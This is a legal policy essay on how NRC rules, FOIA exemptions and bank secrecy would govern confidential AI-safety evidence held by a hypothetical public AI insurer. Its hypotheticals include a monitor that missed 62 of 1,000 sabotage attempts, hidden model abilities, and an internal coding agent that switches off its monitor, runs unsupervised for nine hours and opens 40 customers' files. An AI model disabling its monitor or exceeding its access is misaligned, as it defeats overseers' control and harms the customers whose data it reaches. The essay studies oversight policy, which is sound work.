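Unlike a bank supervisor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear reactors, publishes the documents behind its decisions unless there is a good reason for secrecy. A company that wants to keep something secret has to ask, following the procedure in 10 CFR 2.390. Kuyler (2021), in *The Use of Non-Public Information in the NRC Licensing Process*, dates the rule to 1956, ten years before Congress passed FOIA. Ray Kuyler is a lawyer at the reactor maker Westinghouse, which files many of these requests. The industry calls trade secrets and confidential commercial information "proprietary".

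### How a company asks for secrecy

Under *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding*, a regulation in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), the NRC makes its final records available on its website or in its public reading room. These include letters to and from companies about their licences. The NRC can withhold a record that falls into one of nine categories, which closely follow FOIA's exemptions. To withhold any other record, it must weigh the case for secrecy against the public interest in disclosure and find a compelling reason.

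A company must ask for secrecy when it files a document. It puts a label such as "proprietary" on the first page and on every later page that contains secret material, and notes the reason next to each secret passage. In practice, according to Kuyler, companies put brackets around these passages and add code letters that refer to an accompanying affidavit. They also file a second version with the bracketed text removed, which the NRC recommends and often requires.

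The affidavit identifies the document, the signer's position, the location of each confidential passage and the legal basis for withholding it. The signer must be an officer or senior manager whom the company has specifically authorised to review the information and apply for secrecy. The owner of the information must sign even if somebody else files the document, so a utility cannot sign for a Westinghouse design in its files. The affidavit need not be notarised, because federal law accepts a written declaration made under penalty of perjury.

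The rule has also long required a specific statement of the harm that publication would cause, although the NRC moved to drop this in 2026. For commercial information, the affidavit must also address four factors that the NRC uses to decide whether a passage is proprietary:

- whether the owner has kept the information in confidence;
- whether the owner customarily keeps that type of information in confidence and, unless the company volunteered it, whether there is a rational basis for doing so;
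- whether the company sent the information, and the NRC received it, in confidence;
- whether the information is available from public sources.

A passage that meets this test can still become public if the NRC then finds that the public's right to know the basis and effects of a proposed action outweighs the concern for protecting the information. NRC's *Availability of Official Records* (2003), an earlier amendment to the rule, explains that this public interest covers only what the government is doing and why, not incidental benefits such as an engineer learning something useful from a reactor design.

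After the NRC proposed the amendment in 2001, some commenters objected that the agency had no power to do this balancing. One cited the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without legal authority. The NRC replied in 2003 that it had that authority. It had made the rule under the Atomic Energy Act, which is partly meant to spread unclassified scientific and technical data. A new AI insurer that copied the balancing clause would need similar authority from Congress. Without it, the insurer's staff could break the law by publishing a developer's trade secret, however strong the public interest.

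The NRC said in 2003 that it had "rarely, if ever" released proprietary information over a company's objection. The agency was reassuring the companies it regulates, but Kuyler, writing from the companies' side, repeated the statement in 2021. Usually, the NRC and the company negotiate a public version. The NRC's power to publish probably matters mainly as a bargaining tool, because a company that refuses to reduce the text it brackets as proprietary risks losing protection for all of it.

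### Unmarked, refused and withdrawn documents

If a company forgets to mark a document as proprietary, the NRC has no duty to check it for secrets and may publish it. In 2003 the NRC refused to take on that duty, but it promised to accept any clear label and to work with companies to correct honest mistakes. A correction is of little use if a competitor has already downloaded the document.

If the NRC refuses a request to keep a document confidential, it sends the company its reasons and the date on which it will publish the document. It must set that date a reasonable time ahead. Until 2003 the period was 30 days, and Kuyler reports that refusal notices typically still allow 30 days to ask for the document back. He adds that in past refusals, the information was already public or the owner had not really kept it confidential.

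A company can ask for the return of a document at any stage, but the NRC will keep it if it:

- forms part of the basis of an official decision;
- went to, or came from work for, an NRC advisory committee;
- came up in an open Commission meeting, or the Commission relied on it there;
- is the subject of a FOIA request;
- came from an investigation by the NRC's Office of Investigations.

The NRC can keep a proprietary report for decades without publishing it. But the exceptions to withdrawal apply in the cases where a company is most likely to want its document back. For example, a company cannot withdraw a report once a journalist has requested it under FOIA. Under similar rules, an AI evaluation that an insurer had used to set a premium would also have to stay in the insurer's files, because it was the basis of a decision. This is sensible, because nobody could check the premium later without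 it.

Some companies wanted the NRC to rule on whether a document was confidential before it legally counted as submitted, so that they could withdraw it if the ruling went against them. The NRC rejected the idea. A document generally becomes an agency record, and therefore subject to FOIA, as soon as the agency obtains it in the course of its work. In 1990, a federal court had described a similar scheme at the Food and Drug Administration as "nothing more than an attempt to get around the FOIA".

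### Contractors and hearing parties

The NRC can let some outsiders see a document that it withholds from the public. It can require a company to let contractors and officials from other agencies inspect the document under a protective agreement, a contract that limits what they may do with it. In a licensing hearing, the opposing parties can inspect it under a protective order. The NRC can arrange these inspections even before it has decided on the request for secrecy, and the rule gives the company no veto. The hearing can go into closed session to discuss the document, but if the NRC later decides that the information should be public, it publishes the transcript of that session too.

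Protective orders let critics test secret evidence, but only after they are admitted to a hearing. Kuyler explains that a request for a hearing must generally rest on public information. A company that redacts too much from the public version of a document may therefore prevent a critic with a good case from being admitted and seeing the full version.

Parties to a hearing can also challenge a claim that information is proprietary. In 2015 New York State, which was opposing a new licence for the Indian Point nuclear plant, argued that certain Westinghouse documents should be public. The licensing board upheld Westinghouse's claim that they were proprietary.

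An AI insurer would need the contractor provision immediately, because few government employees can evaluate a frontier model. The hearing provision would require more care, because a party challenging one developer's discount might be a rival developer. In that case, an order would have to restrict access to the confidential evidence to the rival's outside lawyers and experts.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

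Until November 2025, the NRC also considered a fifth factor, which was whether publication was likely to cause substantial harm to the owner's competitive position, given the information's value, the cost of developing it and how easily others could duplicate it. The NRC's *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025) removed this factor because the Supreme Court had rejected the same test under FOIA in 2019. The rule still includes the affidavit's statement of harm and the references to "competitive position" in the balancing test.

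In August 2026 the NRC moved to delete those as well. Under the new text, a company would no longer have to describe any harm, and the NRC would weigh the public's right to know against concern for "the identified information". According to the official notice, NRC (2026), the change would take effect on 26 October unless the NRC received significant adverse comments by 10 September, in which case it would withdraw the change. Anyone copying the rule would need to check which version is in force.

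The NRC calls the August changes administrative, but they leave in place a balancing test that refers to a "demonstrated" concern for protecting the information. It is hard to see how a company could demonstrate that concern without describing the harm disclosure would cause. The NRC noted in 2025 that companies may still volunteer a statement of competitive harm, and they have good reason to, because FOIA's foreseeable-harm test still applies to the agency.

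An AI insurer should probably require the statement of harm that the NRC dropped in 2025. The statement distinguishes passages that would help a rival copy a training method from those that would only embarrass the developer, which the four remaining factors cannot do because a developer keeps both kinds in confidence. Omitting it would also save little labour, since the NRC described its own saving as minor.

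The NRC's *Freedom of Information Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), in force since 6 March, changed a separate part of the rules that mainly covers requests from the public.

### Safeguards Information

Some nuclear information is secret because it would help an attacker. Safeguards Information is detailed, unclassified information about the security of nuclear material and plants, such as the measures that protect vital equipment and the location of that equipment. Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act authorizes the NRC to restrict it, and disclosing it without permission can bring civil and criminal penalties.

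A utility may publish its own trade secrets, but not Safeguards Information about its plant. Anyone who holds Safeguards Information must protect it much as they would a classified document. To see it, a person must need it for their work and pass a check of their trustworthiness and reliability. In some hearings on new reactors, possible opponents can apply for access before they file their case, since they could hardly challenge a plant's security without seeing the security plans. The public's right to know the basis of a decision can justify releasing a trade secret, but not Safeguards Information.

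Security information that is sensitive but doesn't meet the Safeguards definition falls between the two. The NRC's rule treats a plant's correspondence about physical protection as commercial information, which brings it under a FOIA exemption. According to the NRC's *Protection of Sensitive Information*, the agency also protects information about a proposed plant's physical and cyber security without requiring an affidavit.

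The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would change the rules for how companies handle Safeguards Information as part of a wider revision of reactor security requirements.

An AI insurer would need the same division. A report on how a thief could copy a developer's model weights has little commercial value to the developer, so the four factors would protect it poorly. The developer also should not be free to publish the report if other companies have the same security flaw. A category backed by penalties, like Safeguards Information, would suit the report better, but Congress would have to create one.

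### INPO and the Critical Mass case

The best-known dispute over nuclear secrecy concerned reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) wrote voluntarily. The utilities that operate American reactors founded INPO after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 to raise their standards above the legal minimum. INPO sends teams to evaluate each plant and reports the results to its members. It also studies accidents and near misses and warns the whole industry about them.

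INPO shared these two kinds of report with the NRC on different terms. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the terms for plant evaluations, which took place about every 17 months. NRC inspectors had to read each evaluation but could not keep it, copy it or use it as the basis for regulatory action. INPO gave the NRC its event reports on condition that the NRC not publish them without INPO's consent. Because the NRC held the event reports, they were agency records that anyone could request under FOIA.

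Critical Mass Energy Project, a consumer group, asked for the event reports and sued when the NRC refused. INPO told the court that it would stop sharing its reports voluntarily if they became public, and that it would fight any attempt to force it to hand them over. It argued that the reports were valuable because they explained root causes, which often involved human error, and that plant staff would discuss their own and their colleagues' mistakes less frankly if the public could read the reports.

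According to the trial judge in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, Jackson (1990), the group replied that utilities already had to send the NRC public reports of safety events, and that these were truthful even when they revealed human error. It argued that workers had more to fear from their employers, who received INPO's reports anyway, than from newspaper readers. It also said the NRC could demand the information, since it had subpoena powers and controlled the utilities' licences.

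Jackson ruled for the NRC without deciding whether publishing the reports would reduce candour, a question he thought no witness could settle in advance. It was enough that the NRC and INPO both believed it would, because that belief would make their cooperation break down if the reports were published. He also noted the irony that if the NRC's own investigators had written the same reports using INPO's methods, another FOIA exemption would probably have protected them.

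The case went to the federal appeals court in Washington more than once, and CaseBriefsCo's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* describes how it reached a rehearing by the full court. In 1992 the full court let the NRC withhold the reports, holding that information a company volunteers is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented, objecting that courts would no longer check whether a company's customary secrecy was reasonable. The NRC later wrote the majority's approach into 10 CFR 2.390, which is why the "rational basis" question does not apply to volunteered information. The Supreme Court replaced the 1992 test in 2019, but whether a company customarily keeps the information secret remains central to the new test.

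The case is weak evidence that secrecy makes people more candid, since the court relied on what the parties expected. There is better evidence of what the public lost because of secrecy. GAO found that on about 12 occasions in two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year, so the public missed roughly one in 16. In one case, the NRC dropped a draft notice about faulty relief valves at three plants after INPO sent out its own report. Utilities still got the warning, and much of the underlying detail was in their public event reports, but nobody outside the industry learned that the NRC thought the problem might affect other plants. GAO recommended issuing the notices regardless of what INPO had done.

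An AI insurer could read a developer's most sensitive evidence on site, as NRC inspectors read plant evaluations by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Those inspectors are barred from using what they read. The insurer would have to drop that rule, because it would have no reason to read an evaluation it couldn't use to set a price. Its reviewers' notes would still be agency records.

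### What nuclear insurers see

GAO reported in 1991 that INPO gave its plant evaluations to one insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities sponsor. NEIL covers damage to their plants and the cost of replacement power. Companies that insured the utilities' liability to other people did not receive the evaluations.

People in the industry widely say that a good INPO rating lowers a plant's NEIL premium. This is plausible, because NEIL has the evaluations and good reason to use them. But GAO described only who received the reports, and NEIL does not appear to publish a pricing formula as the FDIC does. It is therefore unclear how large any discount is, or how much it depends on INPO's rating rather than NEIL's own judgement. INPO is a good precedent for sharing candid evaluations with an insurer, but it offers little guidance on using them to set premiums.

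NEIL, which had access to INPO's evaluations, is also a different kind of insurer from a public underwriter. A public underwriter would mainly cover harm to people outside the AI company, which makes it more like the liability insurers that did not receive the evaluations. Utilities may have been comfortable sharing their failings with NEIL because they sponsored it and it would not be paying accident victims who might sue them. If AI developers created their own version of INPO, a public insurer could not assume that it would receive the evaluations, so it would have to make access a condition of cover.

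### An AI evaluation under a copied rule

Suppose Congress created a public underwriter whose rule copied 10 CFR 2.390, including the statement of harm. A developer applying for cover sends the underwriter a 60-page evaluation of a new model, along with a public version and an affidavit. The developer follows the NRC's instruction to put secret material in a separate document as far as possible, so the longest secret passages are in an annex. The rule would apply differently to different parts of the report.

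| Part of the report | Developer's claim | Text in the public version | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusion about the model's risk | None | Full text | Publish |
| Technique for revealing abilities that a model hides | Trade secret | One sentence on its purpose | Withhold |
| Monitoring test, in which the monitor missed 62 of 1,000 sabotage attempts | Confidential commercial information | "Missed 5 to 10 per cent" | Depends on how the figure affects the price |
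| Test scores already on the developer's website | Confidential commercial information | Blank | Refuse, because the scores are public |
| Private test questions written by an outside laboratory | Trade secret | List of topics | Withhold, if the laboratory signs its own affidavit |
| Unfixed flaw in the storage of model weights | Security | Nothing | Protect under a separate security rule |

The developer needs the affidavit mainly to justify withholding the hidden-abilities technique. A vice-president authorised to make these claims for the developer could declare that only 15 employees have access to the method, that the developer never publishes such methods because rivals could use them, that it sent the description in confidence, and that a search found nothing similar in print. In the statement of harm, the vice-president could add that the method took eight months to develop and that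 a competent rival could reproduce it in two weeks from the three bracketed pages. An official can check claims like these or ask for proof.

Whether to publish the monitoring result is harder to decide. The developer has kept the figure secret, so it probably counts as confidential, and the underwriter would have to weigh that against the public's right to know the basis of its decision. If good monitoring reduced the premium from $180 million to $100 million, taxpayers would have a strong interest in knowing whether the discount was justified. It might be enough to tell them that the monitor missed between 5 and 10 per cent of attempts. But if the discount were available only to developers whose monitors missed fewer than 6 per cent, the underwriter should publish the exact figure, because the range would hide that this developer, at 6.2 per cent, did not qualify.

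Suppose the developer stamps all 60 pages "proprietary" and signs an affidavit saying that the whole report is commercially sensitive. The rule allows a company to claim a whole page if everything on it is secret, but this claim fails because it covers scores that anyone can read online, and because one general sentence does not address the four factors as specifically as the rule requires. It also covers the outside laboratory's questions without the laboratory's signature. The underwriter would probably ask for a narrower version first, as the NRC tends to. If the developer refused, it could receive a publication date for pages it might easily have protected.

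### Paperwork compared with automatic protection

A bank does none of this for its examination report, which is confidential supervisory information (CSI) from the moment an examiner writes it.

| | Rule copied from 10 CFR 2.390 | Bank examination records |
|---|---|---|
| Who claims secrecy | The company, for each document | Nobody, because protection is automatic |
| Unmarked document | The agency may publish it | Still confidential |
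| Evidence required from the company | Affidavit addressing the four factors | None |
| Public version | Usual | None |
| Company's own right to publish | Unrestricted for its trade secrets | Needs permission or an exception |

The cost of the paperwork is a weak argument against the NRC's approach. A developer that filed 500 documents a year and spent three hours on each, at $300 an hour, would pay $450,000, about 2 per cent of the careful developer's $20 million premium in the earlier illustration. In return, the public would get a readable version of each important document while the decision was still recent. Bank customers usually get no comparable documents unless their bank fails.

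Mistakes are a bigger concern. If staff forgot to mark one document in 500, the underwriter would be free to publish one unprotected file a year, and that file could describe the unfixed flaw. Automatic protection is worth having for security information because a single error could cause the disaster the insurer covers. An error involving commercial secrets costs the developer money, and the developer is best placed to prevent it.

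The NRC's procedure is also poorly suited to urgent reports, because a developer with 72 hours to report a stolen model should not have to use that time drafting an affidavit. The NRC can waive the affidavit, but an AI insurer could do better by treating every incident report as confidential for the first 30 days and requiring the marked version and affidavit by the end of that period.

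## Answering freedom-of-information requests

In a hypothetical case, a developer insured by a public AI underwriter uses an AI agent internally to write code. In March the agent switches off its monitor, runs unsupervised for nine hours and opens files belonging to 40 customers. The developer sends the underwriter an incident file, as its policy requires, and the underwriter raises the developer's premium from $20 million to $35 million. In June a reporter in San Francisco files a FOIA request with the underwriter for every record about the incident. FOIA does not require requesters to say why they want a record.

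FOIA (5 U.S.C. § 552) gives the underwriter 20 working days to decide what to release, and normally no more than ten extra days if the request is unusually complicated. If the underwriter misses the deadline, the reporter can sue without first appealing to the agency. The judge considers the matter afresh, and the underwriter has to justify everything it withholds. The underwriter must also post online any record it has released that others are likely to ask for, so rivals would soon be able to see what the reporter obtained.

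### Whether the underwriter holds an agency record

FOIA covers government corporations and government-controlled corporations as well as ordinary departments, so making the underwriter a corporation would not exempt it from the law. The FDIC and the PBGC both answer FOIA requests.

A pool of private insurers with a federal backstop would probably fall outside FOIA. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that federal grants did not make a private research group an agency, and that only close, day-to-day government supervision might have done so. But if the pool sent the incident file to the Treasury to support a claim on the backstop, the Treasury's copy would be subject to FOIA requests. Congress can also apply FOIA to a company by name, as it did with the passenger railway Amtrak.

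Suppose the developer's lawyers wrote a report on the causes of the incident, and the underwriter's experts read it at the developer's office without taking a copy. The reporter probably could not get the report, though no court appears to have decided a case about documents that officials only read. Under *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), an agency record is one that the agency has created or obtained and that it controls when the request arrives. Under *Forsham*, a right to obtain a document is not enough if the agency never exercised that right.

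Two things could weaken the underwriter's position. First, its experts would have read the report and relied on it. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, ruled that certain files of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were not agency records, although a federal agency was running both companies, because no official had read or relied on the files. Second, FOIA also covers information that a contractor keeps on an agency's behalf for records management. If the policy made the developer store the report as the underwriter's official evidence for the premium, a court might treat the developer's copy as the underwriter's. Requiring the developer to keep its own report for a fixed number of years, as it might for a tax inspector, would be safer.

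The experts' notes are agency records no matter where they wrote them. Exemption 5, which protects an agency's internal deliberations, might cover the experts' opinions, but the agency would need another exemption to withhold the facts they copied down.

### What counts as a trade secret

Since 1983, courts in Washington, D.C., have limited trade secrets under Exemption 4 to secret, commercially valuable plans, formulas, processes and devices that a company uses to make its goods. These must also have taken innovation or substantial effort to develop.

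In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied this definition in *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* to records about beef. Tyson Foods had submitted a table of emission sources and a method of counting emissions when it asked the Agriculture Department to approve a "climate friendly" label. The campaign group that requested these records argued that they merely measured the beef's effect on the climate. Judge Amit Mehta held that they were trade secrets because Tyson needed them to produce beef that qualified for the label. He contrasted them with reports of patients' bad reactions to artificial eye lenses and data on airbag performance, which earlier courts had refused to treat as trade secrets because they described finished products.

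The developer's account of how it retrained the agent after the incident would probably be a trade secret. The log of what the agent did in those nine hours is more like the eye-lens reports. The developer might reply that safety testing is part of making a model, since it won't release a model that fails. The Tyson ruling gives that argument some support, but the argument is stronger for tests run before release than for a record of something that went wrong afterwards.

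### Whether an embarrassing incident is "commercial"

If the log is not a trade secret, the underwriter must show that it is commercial or financial, that it came from a person or company outside the government, and that it is confidential.

Information is not commercial merely because a company could lose customers if it were published. In *CREW v. DOJ* (D.C. Circuit, 2023), the Bureau of Prisons had withheld the names of companies that supplied a drug for federal executions, because they might lose business if people protested. The court said that information must be commercial "in and of itself", meaning that it concerns the exchange of goods or services or the making of a profit. Otherwise, an agency and its contractor could hide anything the public might criticise by agreeing to keep it secret.

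The same judges accepted that safety records can be commercial. They cited earlier rulings on medical device records and on the nuclear reports in *Critical Mass*, which described how companies' products and plants had performed. If customers had paid to use the agent, information about its failure would probably count as commercial, however embarrassing.

But the agent in the example was an internal tool. A 2025 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, suggests that this could be decisive. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*, the court held that information is commercial only if it was made to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. Journalists had requested reports on the number, race and sex of federal contractors' employees. A security company argued that its number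 of guards revealed how many hours of guarding it could sell. The court found that connection too indirect, because the reports omitted wages, schedules and places of work.

Under that test, the developer's best argument would be that the incident affected a service the 40 customers had paid for. If the agent had damaged only the developer's own test files, the log would have little to do with what the developer sells. The reporter may sue in San Francisco, in Washington or where the records are kept, so the reporter could choose the Ninth Circuit's stricter test.

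The case for withholding the new premium has a different weakness, which is that the underwriter set the premium itself. In 2010 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ordered the Federal Reserve to release details of emergency loans it made during the financial crisis. The court held that the Fed had generated the information by deciding to lend and had not obtained it from the borrowers. By the same reasoning, Exemption 4 would not protect the $35 million premium, even though rivals could use it to estimate how risky the underwriter thought the developer was.

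### Argus Leader and the meaning of "confidential"

Until 2019, an agency that wanted to withhold information a company had been forced to submit had to show, in most courts, that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much individual shops received from the food-stamp programme. The Court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given some assurance that it will stay private.

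The Court did not decide whether that assurance is essential. In the Tyson case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that it is not essential when a company volunteers information, and continued to rely on the 1992 *Critical Mass* rule for volunteered records. Whether an insurance application is voluntary would depend on the scheme, but an application could hardly be called voluntary if the developer must buy cover to operate. A written promise of secrecy before the developer files anything would avoid the question of whether an assurance is needed.

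Whether the log stays confidential would otherwise depend on the developer's own conduct. Sharing it with consultants under a confidentiality agreement, as Tyson did, would not end its protection, but normally publishing such logs would. Publishing a short account of the incident would not require release of the whole file, because the D.C. Circuit requires a requester who relies on earlier publication to show that the government has officially released the same specific information, not just similar information.

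### The foreseeable-harm test

Since 2016, an agency has been allowed to withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if the law forbids disclosure.

The Second Circuit's *Seife v. FDA* (2022) was the first appeals court ruling on how this test works under Exemption 4. Charles Seife, a science writer, asked the Food and Drug Administration for the study reports on a Sarepta Therapeutics drug for a fatal muscle disease. The agency had approved the drug although every team of its scientists that reviewed the application had recommended against it. Seife received about 45,000 pages, some with deletions. The government argued that the loss of confidentiality is always enough harm by itself, as a court in California had held. The Second Circuit rejected this because the test would then add nothing to the exemption. The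 harm must be to the submitter's commercial or financial interests, though the agency need not put a dollar figure on it.

Sarepta met the test because a senior executive explained how competitors could use the unpublished details to design their own studies, save research time and predict the company's plans. Seife argued that release would benefit public health, but the court replied that FOIA contains no exception for public-health benefits. A reporter therefore could not overcome Exemption 4 by proving that releasing a developer's file would save lives.

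The developer could explain in the same way how rivals would use its retraining method. The harm from releasing the log would be harder to explain, since the most likely harm is that customers would read about the incident and leave. Losing customers is a commercial harm in the ordinary sense, and *Seife* seems broad enough to include it. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia expressly did not decide whether damage to Tyson's reputation would have been enough, because the competitive harm was sufficient.

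The underwriter wants secrecy because other developers may report less if this file becomes public. Insurers and regulators use this policy argument more than any other, but it is among the weakest under Exemption 4, the exemption they would use most. Exemption 4 protects the submitter, and this harm falls mainly on the underwriter. Some trial judges in Washington do consider whether publication would discourage others from sharing information, but only when that would result from real commercial harm to the submitter.

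Who sent the information also matters. If an outside researcher discovered the agent's behaviour and reported it to the underwriter, the researcher would be the submitter and might have no commercial interest to protect. The developer would then have to argue that the information still belonged to it.

An agency can avoid the harm test by showing that the law forbids disclosure, and agencies sometimes cite the Trade Secrets Act to show this. The Second Circuit did not decide whether Sarepta's information could have been withheld on that basis.

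### The developer's chance to object

President Reagan's Executive Order 12600 of 1987 requires agencies to warn a company before releasing information that the company has marked as confidential, or whose release the agency has reason to think could cause the company substantial competitive harm. The company gets a reasonable time to object. If the agency disagrees with the objection, it must explain why in writing and say when it plans to release the information, which leaves the company time to file a reverse-FOIA suit. The agency doesn't have to warn the company if it has already decided to withhold all of the information.

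If a developer doesn't object to a request, the agency may release its information. In the case about workforce reports, the Labor Department released the reports of every contractor that did not object. It withheld 16,755 reports that 4,141 objecting contractors had submitted, although the Ninth Circuit later affirmed an order to release them. A developer should name a person to receive warnings about requests and keep that person's contact details current.

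The quality of the objection also affects the result. The Bureau of Prisons relied on statements from its own staff and none from the drug suppliers, and the D.C. Circuit found the explanations insufficiently detailed. Sarepta and Tyson supplied detailed statements from senior executives. A Tyson executive's second statement filled gaps in his first by explaining separately how releasing each document would hurt the company. An underwriter's staff could not write such statements alone, because they would not know which details a competitor could use.

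### Releasing the rest of the file

The underwriter cannot withhold a whole document because one paragraph is exempt. It must release any part it can reasonably separate. It must also mark how much it has deleted and name the exemption it relied on, unless doing so would itself cause harm. The table shows how Exemption 4 applies to the file in the example, assuming Congress has passed no special secrecy law.

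| Part of the file | Main difficulty | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Date, length of the incident and a one-paragraph summary | May not be commercial | Release |
| Log of the agent's actions | Internal tool; harm may be only to reputation | Uncertain; release of some entries |
| Account of how the developer retrained the agent | None | Withhold as a trade secret |
| Names of the 40 customers | None, if the developer keeps its customer list private | Withhold |
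| Staff messages joking about the monitor | Embarrassing, but hard to call commercial | Release, without staff names |
| Letter raising the premium to $35 million | The underwriter generated the figure | Release the figure |
| Description of a flaw that other developers' monitors share | The harm falls mostly on other companies | Uncertain, despite the danger |

Records of security flaws are the most worrying case. Exemption 4 protects a submitter's commercial interests, so it may not cover a flaw that attackers could exploit but that has no commercial value to rivals. Exemption 7 protects some records whose release could endanger life, but only if the agency compiled them for law enforcement, which would be hard for an insurer to show. Exemption 1 covers only information that the government has properly classified as a national-security secret, and an insurer that classified large parts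 of its files would struggle to share them with the private experts it needs.

### Whether Exemption 8 could cover an AI developer

Bank supervisors rarely have to argue about whether a fact is commercial, because Exemption 8 covers anything "contained in or related to" examination, operating or condition reports prepared by or for an agency responsible for regulating or supervising financial institutions. An AI developer is not a financial institution in any usual sense, but the exemption's wording could still protect its information in three ways.

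Whether Exemption 8 applies depends on where Congress puts the underwriter. Read literally, the exemption covers examination reports prepared for the use of an agency that supervises financial institutions, and does not require the reports to be about a bank. If the FDIC became the AI underwriter, it could argue that its reports on AI developers qualify. Courts have read the exemption broadly since the 1970s, but this would stretch it well beyond its purpose.

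A second argument could apply to a backstop that reinsured private insurers. A trial court in Washington has treated stock exchanges as financial institutions, so insurers might qualify too. If the underwriter supervised the insurers in the scheme, a developer's incident file could be "related to" the underwriter's examination of the insurer that covered that developer. This argument is more plausible than the first, but it would not help an underwriter that dealt directly with developers.

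Third, Congress could change the definition of "financial institution" in Exemption 8. In July 2010, it gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a broad FOIA exemption for its examinations. After criticism from the press and open-government groups, Congress repealed that exemption less than three months later and instead declared that every company the SEC examines under the main securities-trading statute is a "financial institution" for Exemption 8. Congress could do the same for AI developers, although the label would be odd.

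A dispute over HSBC shows how far Exemption 8 protects confidential reports. In 2012 the bank admitted failing to control money laundering and accepted an outside monitor, whose 2015 report ran to more than a thousand pages. The journalist Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed sued for its release in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's case summary, *Leopold v. DOJ* (2022), the trial court held that Exemption 8 covered the entire report even though an independent monitor had written it. The D.C. Circuit (2024) sent the case back because the government also had to show that releasing any portion could foreseeably harm an interest the exemption protects.

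In *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia then let the government withhold the entire report. Judge Rudolph Contreras read a redacted version and was unconvinced by several of the government's arguments. He thought that a few more deletions would stop criminals from exploiting the report, and he doubted that banks facing prosecution would become far less cooperative if parts of such reports were published. He accepted that employees might speak more guardedly, which justified withholding the findings that relied on them. Only the argument about foreign regulators justified withholding everything, including routine passages about method. Those regulators had expected complete secrecy, and a British regulator said under oath that it might refuse to share information in future.

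The plaintiffs have appealed again. The *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, by the Bank Policy Institute, American Bankers Association and U.S. Chamber of Commerce, supports the government.

If Exemption 8 covered the public insurer, the insurer could argue that disclosure would make AI developers less candid with it, an argument that Exemption 4 largely excludes. But Congress created Exemption 8 to prevent bank runs and protect relations between banks and their supervisors. Redefining "financial institution" to include AI companies would not by itself settle which harms count for them. Congress would also need to specify the interests to be protected, so it might as well write a separate secrecy law.

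### Exemption 3 and the missing paragraph number

For Exemption 3 to apply, another federal statute must either leave the agency no choice about withholding records, or set criteria for withholding or identify types of records to withhold. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, courts in Washington look for this in the statute's text, not in its legislative history. If a record qualifies, the agency does not have to show that disclosure would cause foreseeable harm. An underwriter also would not have to argue about whether information about an embarrassing incident was commercial.

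Under the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009, a secrecy statute enacted after 28 October 2009 can exempt records from FOIA only if it specifically cites paragraph (b)(3) of section 552. The citation shows that Congress knew it was creating an exception. A drafter who copies an older statute can easily miss this requirement. For example, the PBGC's secrecy clause, which dates from 1994, exempts pension filings from disclosure under "section 552" without mentioning the paragraph. That was enough in 1994, but the same words in a new AI insurance law might fail. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists the clauses courts have accepted, so anyone borrowing from it should check when each was enacted.

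Courts disagree about how strictly to enforce the rule that newer statutes must cite Exemption 3 to block disclosure. In *Long v. ICE* (2015), a trial judge in Washington refused to let the government rely on a 2014 information-security statute that did not cite the exemption. The leading dispute concerns the Tiahrt Rider, a provision in spending laws that restricts the release of gun-trace data from crimes. According to Justia's *Center for Investigative Reporting v. USDOJ*, the Ninth Circuit held in 2021 that the rider did not exempt the requested data. The version in force was enacted after 2009 and did not refer to Exemption 3.

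The Second Circuit had reached the opposite result in December 2020. Everytown Law (2020), representing a gun-control group that wanted the data, argued that Congress could repeal the citation rule but had to do so clearly. The court ruled for the government, reasoning that one Congress cannot dictate the words a later Congress must use when the later law's meaning is plain. This is probably the better constitutional argument, since an ordinary statute cannot bind future legislators. But it invites lawsuits over carelessly drafted clauses, which drafters can avoid by adding "(b)(3)".

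FOIA Advisor, a news site, describes a law-journal article that calls the 2009 requirement "needless" and urges Congress to repeal it. If the requirement stays, Congress may still be able to fix a mistake by passing a new secrecy statute, because courts have sometimes applied such statutes to requests already before them. The new statute would not protect documents the agency had already released.

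### What the FRONTIER Act would protect

Section 5(r) of the House of Representatives bill has this problem. It says that assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials disclosed to the Under Secretary under section 5 are "exempt from disclosure under section 552 of title 5", but it does not cite paragraph (b)(3).

No court appears to have ruled on this wording in a statute passed after 2009. The government could argue that the clause takes the records out of FOIA directly, without needing Exemption 3. Because the clause names FOIA's own section, applying the citation rule strictly would leave it with almost no effect, a result courts usually try to avoid. The government would therefore have a good chance in New York and a more doubtful one in California, where a requester in San Francisco could choose to sue.

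The clause's protection is also limited. An independent verification organization (IVO) must send the Under Secretary a supplemental report within seven days of finding that its earlier favourable assessment of a developer is no longer valid. These reports may be the most sensitive documents in the system, but Section 5(r) does not mention them. To protect them under the clause, the government would have to argue that they are a kind of assessment report. The Attorney General can also demand the unredacted reports, but the clause protects only what goes to the Under Secretary.

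Section 5(r) does not cover incident reports, because developers would file those under section 4. Section 4 provides a way to report "confidentially" but contains no FOIA exemption, and the word "confidentially" cannot create one under a rule that requires a citation. The same gap affects the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use and the unredacted copies that developers must send when they publish a redacted report.

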